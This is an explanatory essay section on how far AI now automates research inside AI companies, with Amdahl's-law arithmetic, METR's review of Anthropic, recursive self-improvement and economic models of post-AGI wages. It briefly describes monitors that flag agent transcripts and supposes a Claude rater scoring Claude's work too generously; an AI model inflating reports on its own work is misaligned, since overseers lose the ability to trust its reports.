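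Many conjectures also have exact statements that mathematicians agreed on long ago. Outside mathematics, it is often hard to say what would count as success. A hospital that wants a better rota has to decide how much weight to give to cost, tired nurses and longer queues. A program can check whether a rota breaks the rules on rest, but someone has to choose those weights.

If this explanation is right, other fields will follow in an order that depends more on how quickly and reliably people can check the work than on how clever it seems. Software is close to mathematics because programs can be tested automatically, though tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Drug research is much further from mathematics. If each candidate has a one in a thousand chance of working, a laboratory that can test ten a year has about a 1 percent chance of success in a year, however quickly AI proposes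 new candidates.

Automatic checking can't fully explain which tasks AI does well. Language models wrote fluent essays before they could reliably prove theorems, even though no program can certify that an essay is good. Training on large amounts of text seems to be enough to make a model competent, while a good checker helps it surpass the people it learned from. This fits METR's finding that AI models failed to design a single useful test of other AI systems, since nobody can score a test design automatically. Understanding AI suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

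Skill at mathematics could also carry over into fields without a checker of their own. If a drug laboratory tests ten candidates a year, and a model understands chemistry well enough to raise each candidate's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in ten, then by the formula the laboratory's chance of at least one success that year would rise from 1 percent to 65 percent.

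## Software and AI research inside the laboratories

AI research is harder to check than mathematics but easier than drug development. Automatic tests catch many coding errors within minutes, while testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks of computing. The companies that build AI also get the newest models first, so if AI is going to push people out of technical work, it should happen there early.

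### What the companies measure

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers. They could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their tasks to Claude, mostly the tedious ones. One engineer described the feeling of "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job" (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*).

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's leaders have claimed 90 percent or more, but they count scripts and experimental code. The lower figure may be an underestimate, because other software generated some of the remaining code.

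The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity, not quality.

A newer measure covers all of AI research and development, not just code. In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26 percent of this work at Anthropic, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents. One Claude model studied how staff did each kind of task, and another rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. More than 90 percent of the work was rated as collaboration or higher,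 and none as fully autonomous.

A Claude model that rates Claude's work too generously would inflate the 26 percent figure. That bias could explain the growth since February only if the ratings had also become more generous. But the growth could look larger than it is if many tasks were just below the "leads" cut-off in February, because a modest improvement would have moved them all above it.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. For every eight-hour day of human work, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents.

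As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. An agent that runs for three hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

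OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal share of the text OpenAI's agents produced. This is weak evidence that agents play little part in planning, because a plan that determines a month of coding can fit on one page.

The companies produced all these figures themselves. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited Anthropic's coding figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public.

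### Why research speeds up less than coding

If AI makes one part of a job faster, the other parts limit the gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose that a share *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, becomes *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI can now do 80 hours of that work ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to eight and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never be more than five times as fast.

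| Share of former working time that AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Using Anthropic's 80 percent for *f* would be a mistake, because it is a share of the code and *f* is a share of the time. An engineer might spend 40 percent of her week writing code and the rest planning, reading, talking to colleagues and waiting for results. If Claude instantly writes 80 percent of her code, it does work that used to fill 32 percent of her week, and she works about 1.5 times as fast.

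Work that AI can't speed up also takes up a larger share of people's time. In the 28-hour project, the human part has grown from 20 to 71 percent of the hours, although the amount of human work hasn't increased. Researchers at a highly automated company could therefore be as busy as before.

Checking reduces the gain further. If people need 15 minutes to check each hour of work they hand over, the 80 hours in the example require 20 hours of checking. The project then takes at least 40 hours instead of 20, and the maximum speedup falls from five times to 2.5 times. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. People also can't review everything the agents do. According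 to IT之家, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for closer inspection, and about 50 reach a person.

Studies of software developers show the same kind of gap, with larger gains in coding than in results. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. If both of these percentages described the same developers, and more activity meant faster coding, the formula would put coding at about 36 percent of the work behind a release. That share is plausible, but the figures don't test the formula, because many other values of *f* and *s* would also give 30 percent.

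The formula also wrongly assumes that people keep doing the same work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on this, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years saved would exaggerate the gain, but the formula leaves them out and so misses a real improvement.

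### Whether research at Anthropic now moves twice as fast

Anthropic's staff give very high estimates of how much AI increases their output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. In October, users of the best internal model estimated around 12 times on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before.

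These answers are poor evidence about the company as a whole. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considered the October answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because a faster employee doesn't make the company faster by the same factor.

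Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, the March figure means Anthropic would be no worse off without any AI help if its technical employees could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

A METR researcher, Kwa (2026), argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies that researchers' output has more than doubled. He assumes that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, and some of his colleagues disagree. If, for example, output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code when everything else is fixed, eight times the code raises output 2.8-fold. But if half the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles.

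A company's overall research pace matters more than any individual's productivity, and Anthropic's assessment of its own pace changed within months. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident that the pace had not doubled, because its most concrete tests no longer showed further improvement. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the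 company's early-warning threshold.

METR's independent assessment followed in November, after 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

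The result depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses their scores. Three of the models were unreleased, and Zvi concedes that someone looking only at the public ones could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

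METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's report in a post, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post.

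If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, research without AI would move at 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore makes research about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That is less than the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold, which concerns the effect of AI alone, but the estimates are too rough to show whether the company has reached it.

Anthropic has since declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November that bases this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, the company had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other is largely a forecast.

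All these estimates compare people who have AI with people who don't. Testing whether people are still pivotal would require comparing people and AI together with AI alone, and none of the company-wide figures does that. In the interviews, staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. McCandlish writes that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. So people at Anthropic still contribute, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

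### Whether people still judge research better

Anthropic believes that people keep an advantage in what researchers call taste, which includes choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Taste is harder to measure than speed, and the available tests measure only parts of it.

AI does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task requires little taste because the model can time every attempt and get immediate feedback, as it does when Lean checks a proof.

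In another project, agents also had to design the experiments. They studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing and a combined 800 hours, which is ten times the researchers' total if each worked 40 hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

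Anthropic tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed Claude only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged Claude's suggestion better 51 percent of the time with the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time with Mythos Preview in April.

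The test favoured the model because the researchers had gone wrong in all of those cases. On another 127 moments, in which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time when researchers had gone wrong and 20 percent when they had chosen well, it would match them overall only if they went wrong in more than two-thirds of such moments. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is still informative, because all the models faced the same cases.

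A researcher could also ask Claude for a suggestion and use it if it is better than her own idea. As with a freestyle chess team, this works only if she can tell which is better, which also takes taste.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This suggests that doing every step competently isn't enough to produce good research, although two papers are a very small sample and the authors may have preferred their own approach. But in August, Anthropic reported that methods from automated researchers had beaten ideas from 28 people. This is more direct evidence against a lasting human advantage than the speed test, because the AI had to come up with the methods as well as carry them out. People set the problem, however,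 so the result doesn't show that AI would have chosen one worth solving.

### A lasting limit or the next thing to automate

Anthropic gives two reasons to think that a lack of research taste won't hold AI back for long. One is that most progress needs little taste. Breakthroughs are years apart, and between them researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which AI already does well. The other is that taste may be an ability like any other, which models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

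The company also says it could be wrong if more computing power and data don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress might then have to wait for a new idea. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it can measure has stopped improving. That is only modest evidence, since an S-curve looks like an exponential until late, and this kind of judgement is the ability that Anthropic's measurements cover worst.

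Amdahl's formula assumes *f* is fixed, so it can't settle the dispute over whether *f* will keep rising. Every time AI halves the share of work that only people can do, the maximum speed-up doubles. Research can go at most five times as fast if people do 20 percent of the work, ten times as fast at 10 percent, and twenty times at 5 percent. People can therefore limit the pace of research even when they do very little of it. They stop limiting it only if their share falls to zero, and Anthropic expects the availability of computing power would then set the pace.

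Many researchers worry about a feedback loop in which each AI model helps build a better one, which then does more of the work on the model after it. They call the loop recursive self-improvement once AI can develop its own successor without people. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how fast research gets harder.

Suppose that developing a new generation of models takes six months, and that each generation cuts the time needed for the same amount of research by 20 percent. If every generation needs the same amount of research, the next intervals are 4.8 months, then 3.8, and so on, and even an endless series of generations would take only 30 months. (Training takes time and chips are limited, so the intervals couldn't actually shrink to nothing.) But if each generation needs 25 percent more research than the last, the two effects cancel, and a new one arrives every six months. If each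 needs 40 percent more, the intervals get 12 percent longer every time. Whether progress explodes or slows down therefore depends on small differences in how quickly research gets harder, and nobody has measured this precisely.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the obstacles, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment that matters most to this dispute.

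Naam claims that benchmarks increasingly overstate what AI can do inside companies. If he is right, the case for an explosion is weaker. METR's figures don't rule this out, because they come mostly from well-specified tasks, and people now do much of the work that is hard to specify. AI could improve twice as fast on the tests and much more slowly on that work. The figures are also consistent with AI mastering the harder work a year later, as happened with open-ended coding. By Anthropic's measure, which again relies on Claude as the judge, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May.

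People close to the subject did not foresee how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Zvi notes that Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They seem to have underestimated a cause that had barely begun to take effect, rather than miscalculated a trend. Forecasts of the next step differ widely. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, whereas OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

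Even a company that automated all its research could choose how fast to go. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons, and the computing power used for such models fell by 59 percent the following week. But its researchers moved other work onto the freed machines. This offset about 85 percent of the drop, so the restriction changed which models OpenAI trained much more than how much training it did.

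Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides whether research counts as capability research or as safety research, which is exempt. The wait slows Anthropic little while each generation takes six months. If generations ever took a month, the wait would take up about half the time before each model's successor arrived, and Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to drop the rule.

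## An economic model in which human work is no longer needed for growth

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers could do every part of every job. He concludes that output would grow as fast as compute and that people could still find paid work, but that their wages would shrink to almost nothing as a share of national income.

Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Anyone can check his mathematics, so this connection matters mainly when judging his choice of assumptions.

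### Two assumptions and two kinds of work

In the model, all output comes from tasks, and either people or computers can do each one:

work done = human work + compute / *α*

Here *α* is the amount of compute that replaces one hour of human work at that task. If *α* is infinite, no amount of compute can do the task.

Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every task, which is his definition of AGI. At that point, somebody knows how to do all valuable work with compute, although it may cost more than hiring a person. He also assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit.

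"Compute" includes the energy and machines needed for physical work, such as a robot that does plumbing. For work that depends on human contact, Restrepo uses a high *α* instead of an infinite one. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Few would, but the example favours his case because parents want a doctor to cure their child more than they want human contact.

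Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows forever. His suggested examples are producing energy, feeding people, science, logistics, decision-making and national security. A task is supplementary if output can grow forever while both the amount of the task and the value of doing a little more of it stay limited. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality and customer support, and perhaps the work of academic economists. People may still love supplementary work. For example, a city can keep getting richer with a fixed number of pianists, as long as its residents don't bid up the price of a recital without limit.

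Restrepo uses "bottleneck" to mean a task that a growing economy always needs more of, whoever does it. The word caused confusion when Restrepo presented the model to other economists. Benzell and Fradkin report in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about the paper, that the economists took it to mean a small step that AI can't yet do, such as human code review at Anthropic.

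### Why compute takes over the bottlenecks

Once *α* is finite everywhere, output can grow as fast as compute, because the economy could spread its compute over all tasks. This assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output.

Suppose nursing is bottleneck work that only people do so far, and that 1,000 units of compute could replace an hour of it. If a unit of compute earns $1 elsewhere, it makes sense to leave nursing to people while an hour is worth less than $1,000. But the number of nurses is limited, so another hour of nursing becomes more valuable as the rest of the economy grows. Once that hour is worth more than $1,000, compute adds more value in nursing than it would elsewhere. The same thing eventually happens to every bottleneck task.

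Nurses could still work alongside the machines, because "automated" here means that machines do some of the nursing and can provide more of it without more people. Another hour of supplementary work may never be worth $1,000, so people may continue to do all of it even though machines could do it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, takes this to mean that AI won't automate most jobs because they aren't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious, calling it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will stay with people. He says the line between the two kinds of work depends on what people will want in future.

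### From a product to a sum

An economy with only two tasks, calculation and care, is enough to show what AGI changes in the model. It has 100 hours of human work, and its output is

output = √(calculation × care)

Each unit of compute does one unit of calculation, and before AGI only people can provide care. With 100 units of compute and 100 hours of care, output is 100. Without people, it is zero. Because the two inputs multiply, more compute makes each hour of care more valuable. If compute grows to 10,000 units with care unchanged, output rises to 1,000, and an extra hour of care adds about 5 units of output instead of 0.5.

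Now suppose that four units of compute can replace an hour of care. The 100 hours of human work are then worth 400 units of compute. Once there is enough compute for machines to do some of the caring, the best possible output is (compute + 400) / 4. Restrepo proves that the same thing happens whatever the original formula, as long as it has constant returns:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

*Y* is output, *Q* is compute, *H* is human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and *A* is a constant. Supplementary work that only people do also adds to output, up to a limit. The table shows the example after AGI.

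| Compute | Output with people | Output without people | Loss if people leave | Value of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 2,500 | 4% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,100 | 250,000 | 0.04% | 1 |

In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute. If machines also do the science, output grows faster, at *g* × (1 + 1/*β*), where *g* is the growth rate of compute and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With *g* at 20 percent a year and *β* at 2, output grows 30 percent a year. Growth doesn't explode in this model, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given.

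### What happens to wages

People still earn a wage after AGI because compute has other uses. In the example, an hour of care frees four units of compute, each of which could produce a quarter of a unit of output elsewhere, so the hour is worth one unit of output. Nobody will pay more than that, because four units of compute would do the same job. Workers in supplementary jobs that machines don't do earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise machines would do those jobs too. Wages therefore stop rising while output continues to grow.

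How the economy reaches this point depends on whether compute or know-how arrives last. If machines learn to provide care while compute is still scarce, the hourly wage rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1 and stays there. If they learn it when there are already 10,000 units of compute, output jumps from 1,000 to 2,600 while the wage falls from 5 to 1. Restrepo describes both kinds of transition and expects the sudden kind to increase inequality, because people whose work AI can't yet do earn large premiums until it can. Lichtenberg sees something similar among American construction workers on data centres, who earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites. But a building boom would raise their pay even if nobody expected AI to replace builders.

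Restrepo nevertheless argues that AGI can't make workers as a group worse off. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things as people did before, the rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding, which equals their wages. If they produced more in the zone than they had earned outside it, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so no such move can raise output. Total wages after AGI must therefore be at least as high as before.

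"Before" here means an economy with no computers at all. In the example, people would then split their time between the two tasks and produce 0.5 per hour, so a wage of 1 is an improvement. But someone who was earning 5 just before machines could do her job would see her wage fall to 1. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this objection in *Discussion*, a reply to the paper. They doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, and note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

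The argument also assumes that only labour and compute are scarce. Seth Benzell objects that people who went off to live without AGI would need wood and land, which the machines might use up first. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails in that case, but replies that wages and the income from land together would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But tenants don't own the land they live on, and a tenant whose wage falls as her rent rises is worse off even if the total goes up.

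### How quickly the labour share could fall

The formula for output also limits the labour share:

labour share ≤ *H* / (*Q* + *H*)

As compute grows, this goes to zero. To show how quickly, Restrepo compares human brains with computers. He puts today's total compute at about 10^21 operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second in one passage and 10^15 to 10^18 in another.

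At 10^15 operations per brain, eight billion people amount to 8 × 10^24, which is 8,000 times the compute in that estimate. Compute would have to double 13 times to draw level, at which point the labour share could be at most half. Ten more doublings would bring the limit down to about 0.1 percent. (Lichtenberg reports 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined, which would put computers far ahead already, but Restrepo means it per person.)

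According to the paper, the world's compute grew from 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second between 1980 and 2007, doubling about every 2.7 years. The trends in AI spending and hardware that Genewein and colleagues describe imply a doubling about every six months.

| Operations a second per brain | Doublings until compute equals all brains | Doublings until the labour share is at most 0.1% | Years, doubling every 6 months | Years, doubling every 2.7 years |
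|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 13 | 23 | 12 | 62 |
| 10^16 | 16 | 26 | 13 | 70 |
| 10^18 | 23 | 33 | 17 | 89 |

Some of these doublings have probably happened since 2023. The uncertainty about the brain matters less than the pace of growth, because a thousandfold difference is only about ten doublings. The faster rate can't last long if it depends on ever-higher spending.

A bigger uncertainty is whether brains are the right measure. A program that prepares tax returns doesn't have to simulate an accountant's brain, so it might replace her using far less compute, and her share would fall sooner. The limit also applies only once machines can do all bottleneck work, and we can't work out from the calculation when that will be.

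Benzell thinks labour's share of income, now about 60 percent, has a better than 90 percent chance of falling a great deal within a century of AGI, but less than a 10 percent chance of dropping below 1 percent. He thinks average real wages have a 70 percent chance of being higher by then. Reading the paper barely changed either estimate. His co-host Andrey Fradkin doubts that we can learn much about the next hundred years from a result about the infinite future.

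### Whether people would be missed

The paper's title comes from its last paragraph, where Restrepo writes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Restrepo contrasts this with the present, when work gives people a sense that others would miss them and the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

In the model, people eventually fail the removal test as producers. With a million units of compute, the example economy loses only 0.04 percent of its output if everybody stops working, and it keeps growing at almost exactly the same rate. People still add 100 units in each of the last three rows of the output table, as much as the whole economy produced at the start, but this becomes a smaller share of output as the rest of the economy grows.

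The model can't show whether people keep a deciding role. Nobody in it chooses how much compute to build or what to use it for, because the model assumes that compute grows and that markets maximise output. What counts as valuable output still depends on what people want, though AI could influence that too, as Kulveit warned. Benzell argues that society's decision about how much of its income to reinvest would matter more than it does now, because growth in an economy that runs on compute depends on it.

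However, Restrepo also lists decision-making as a likely bottleneck, and in his model machines eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People would lose only a productive role if he means decisions like planning delivery routes, but they could lose control of what the economy is for if he means decisions like choosing a country's laws. The mathematics represents both kinds of decision as tasks to complete, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

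### What comparative advantage guarantees

Restrepo's result seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which Kulveit illustrated with contracts and gardens. A similar example shows how much people can gain from it. Suppose an AI system can translate 1,000 pages or paint 100 portraits in an hour, while a painter can do one page or one portrait. The system gives up ten pages of translation for each portrait it paints, while the painter gives up only one. Both gain if they trade each portrait for more than one page and fewer than ten. If she trades eight portraits a day for five pages each, she gets 40 pages instead of the eight she could have translated herself.

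Trade makes the painter better off, but it doesn't guarantee her a living. She can never get more than ten translated pages for a portrait, because above that price the system would do better to paint its own. That limits her to 80 pages a day. If competition between AI systems has pushed the price of translation down to a tenth of a cent a page, she earns at most eight cents a day. This might be enough if machines have made food just as cheap, but probably not if food still needs scarce land. Her work also isn't important to the economy, since the system could paint her day's portraits in under five minutes.

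Restrepo explains why the machines wouldn't leave all the painting to people. If they did, translations would keep growing while the number of portraits stayed the same, which is efficient only if portraits are supplementary work. If portraits are a bottleneck, the machines have to paint as well. Comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one side is vastly larger, it usually makes both goods, and its costs set the price. The painter then gets ten pages per portrait, the best price that trade can offer her. This is the same limit on wages as before, because the system can translate ten pages in the time her portrait saves it.

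In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors replaced in farming. Horses could still pull things after tractors arrived, and they surely had a comparative advantage in some job, meaning one where they were least bad relative to tractors. But a comparative advantage doesn't guarantee earning enough to cover the cost of staying alive, and farmers stopped keeping horses when their work was worth less than their feed.

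The usual reply to the comparison between workers and horses is that people own houses, pensions and shares, and can vote to tax those who own more. Ownership and taxes could matter far more than wages. If labour receives 0.1 percent of national income, a 1 percent tax on the income from compute would raise about ten times as much as everyone earns in wages. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

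People can't rely on ownership or voting to protect them. Lichtenberg quotes Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, as saying that 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets. Thompson and colleagues fear that great wealth could give the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power. Voting helps only if the government still has to respect the result. The horse comparison therefore works well for people's productive role, but it gives little idea of how they would use their power as owners and citizens, or how long they would keep it.

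### Objections to the assumptions

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute can replace all human work. Spectators value sport, for example, because people struggle and achieve something, and it's hard to say what the machine equivalent would be. Thompson and colleagues don't think this seriously undermines Restrepo's claim about growth, because output can keep growing if machines can do enough of the other tasks. Their definition of AGI requires only that it can do those tasks.

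The objection is stronger against the claim about the labour share, because that share depends on people's tastes, as Cunningham's example of human teachers and therapists showed. Restrepo rules out a lasting need for humans by assuming that enough compute can substitute for a human. This assumption is plausible for medical diagnosis but much less so for a football match.

Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption of constant returns. Rare minerals may limit growth however much compute there is, and people may tire of some goods or want goods that are valuable because others don't have them. Suppose output is √(compute × materials) and the supply of materials is fixed. A hundredfold increase in compute then raises output only tenfold, and each unit of compute is worth a tenth of what it was. The limit on wages also falls to a tenth, because it depends on the value of the compute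 needed to replace a worker. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. If the supply doesn't grow fast enough, AGI could make workers poorer in absolute terms as well as relative to everyone else.

Compute may also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors grew about 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite one analysis of jobs computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would often remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. A cost that halves every year falls a thousandfold in ten years, so this can be true only of tasks that are extremely expensive to automate at first.

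If compute grows slowly, the transition could last so long that it matters more than the final state. But growth could also be faster than in the past if machines build more machines. Fradkin points out that nothing in the model prevents an automated factory from tripling in size within a week.

### Weak links

Weak-link models in economics suggest that people could remain essential even after machines do most of the work. They are named for the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, better engines would not have saved the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold.

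Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of national income that goes to those tasks, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. When *σ* is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 − *s*), which is Amdahl's law for an infinitely fast machine.

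| Ease of substitution, *σ* | Gain from infinite software (2% of the economy) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (a third of the economy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3, for which their preliminary paper gives the gain from cognitive work as 18 percent. Even with unlimited thinking, physical tasks such as plumbing and growing crops would still limit production. The last column shows how much the conclusion depends on *σ*.

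History gives this view some support. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a later article by Charles Jones, a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has for 150 years. This is good evidence that making one input almost free doesn't transform an economy, but weaker evidence about a technology that could eventually supply the other inputs too.

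Jones and Tonetti consider three ways in which automation might end:

- Machines eventually do everything. Growth explodes, and all income goes to the owners of capital.
- People always have to do about 3 percent of tasks. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, and almost all income goes to labour.
- Machines keep taking over tasks but never reach the last one. Capital's share of income settles at a little over a third.

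If people always have to do a few essential tasks, such as running a kindergarten or rewiring an old house, Restrepo's conclusion reverses. Everything else becomes so abundant that nearly all the value lies in the work machines can't do, and output would fall to zero if people stopped working. The two models are compatible because Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute can replace people at every task. Whether the economy would still need people depends on that assumption, which neither paper proves or disproves.

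Growth figures might not show which of these futures is coming. If machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti's three cases look the same for about 75 years, and income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. In the model, incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

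These figures rest on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much work machines had taken over since 1950 by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. They call the measurement "heroic" and warn that their numbers may change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13 percent growth by 2040 for Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, but the blog's author expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will happen sooner than they allow.

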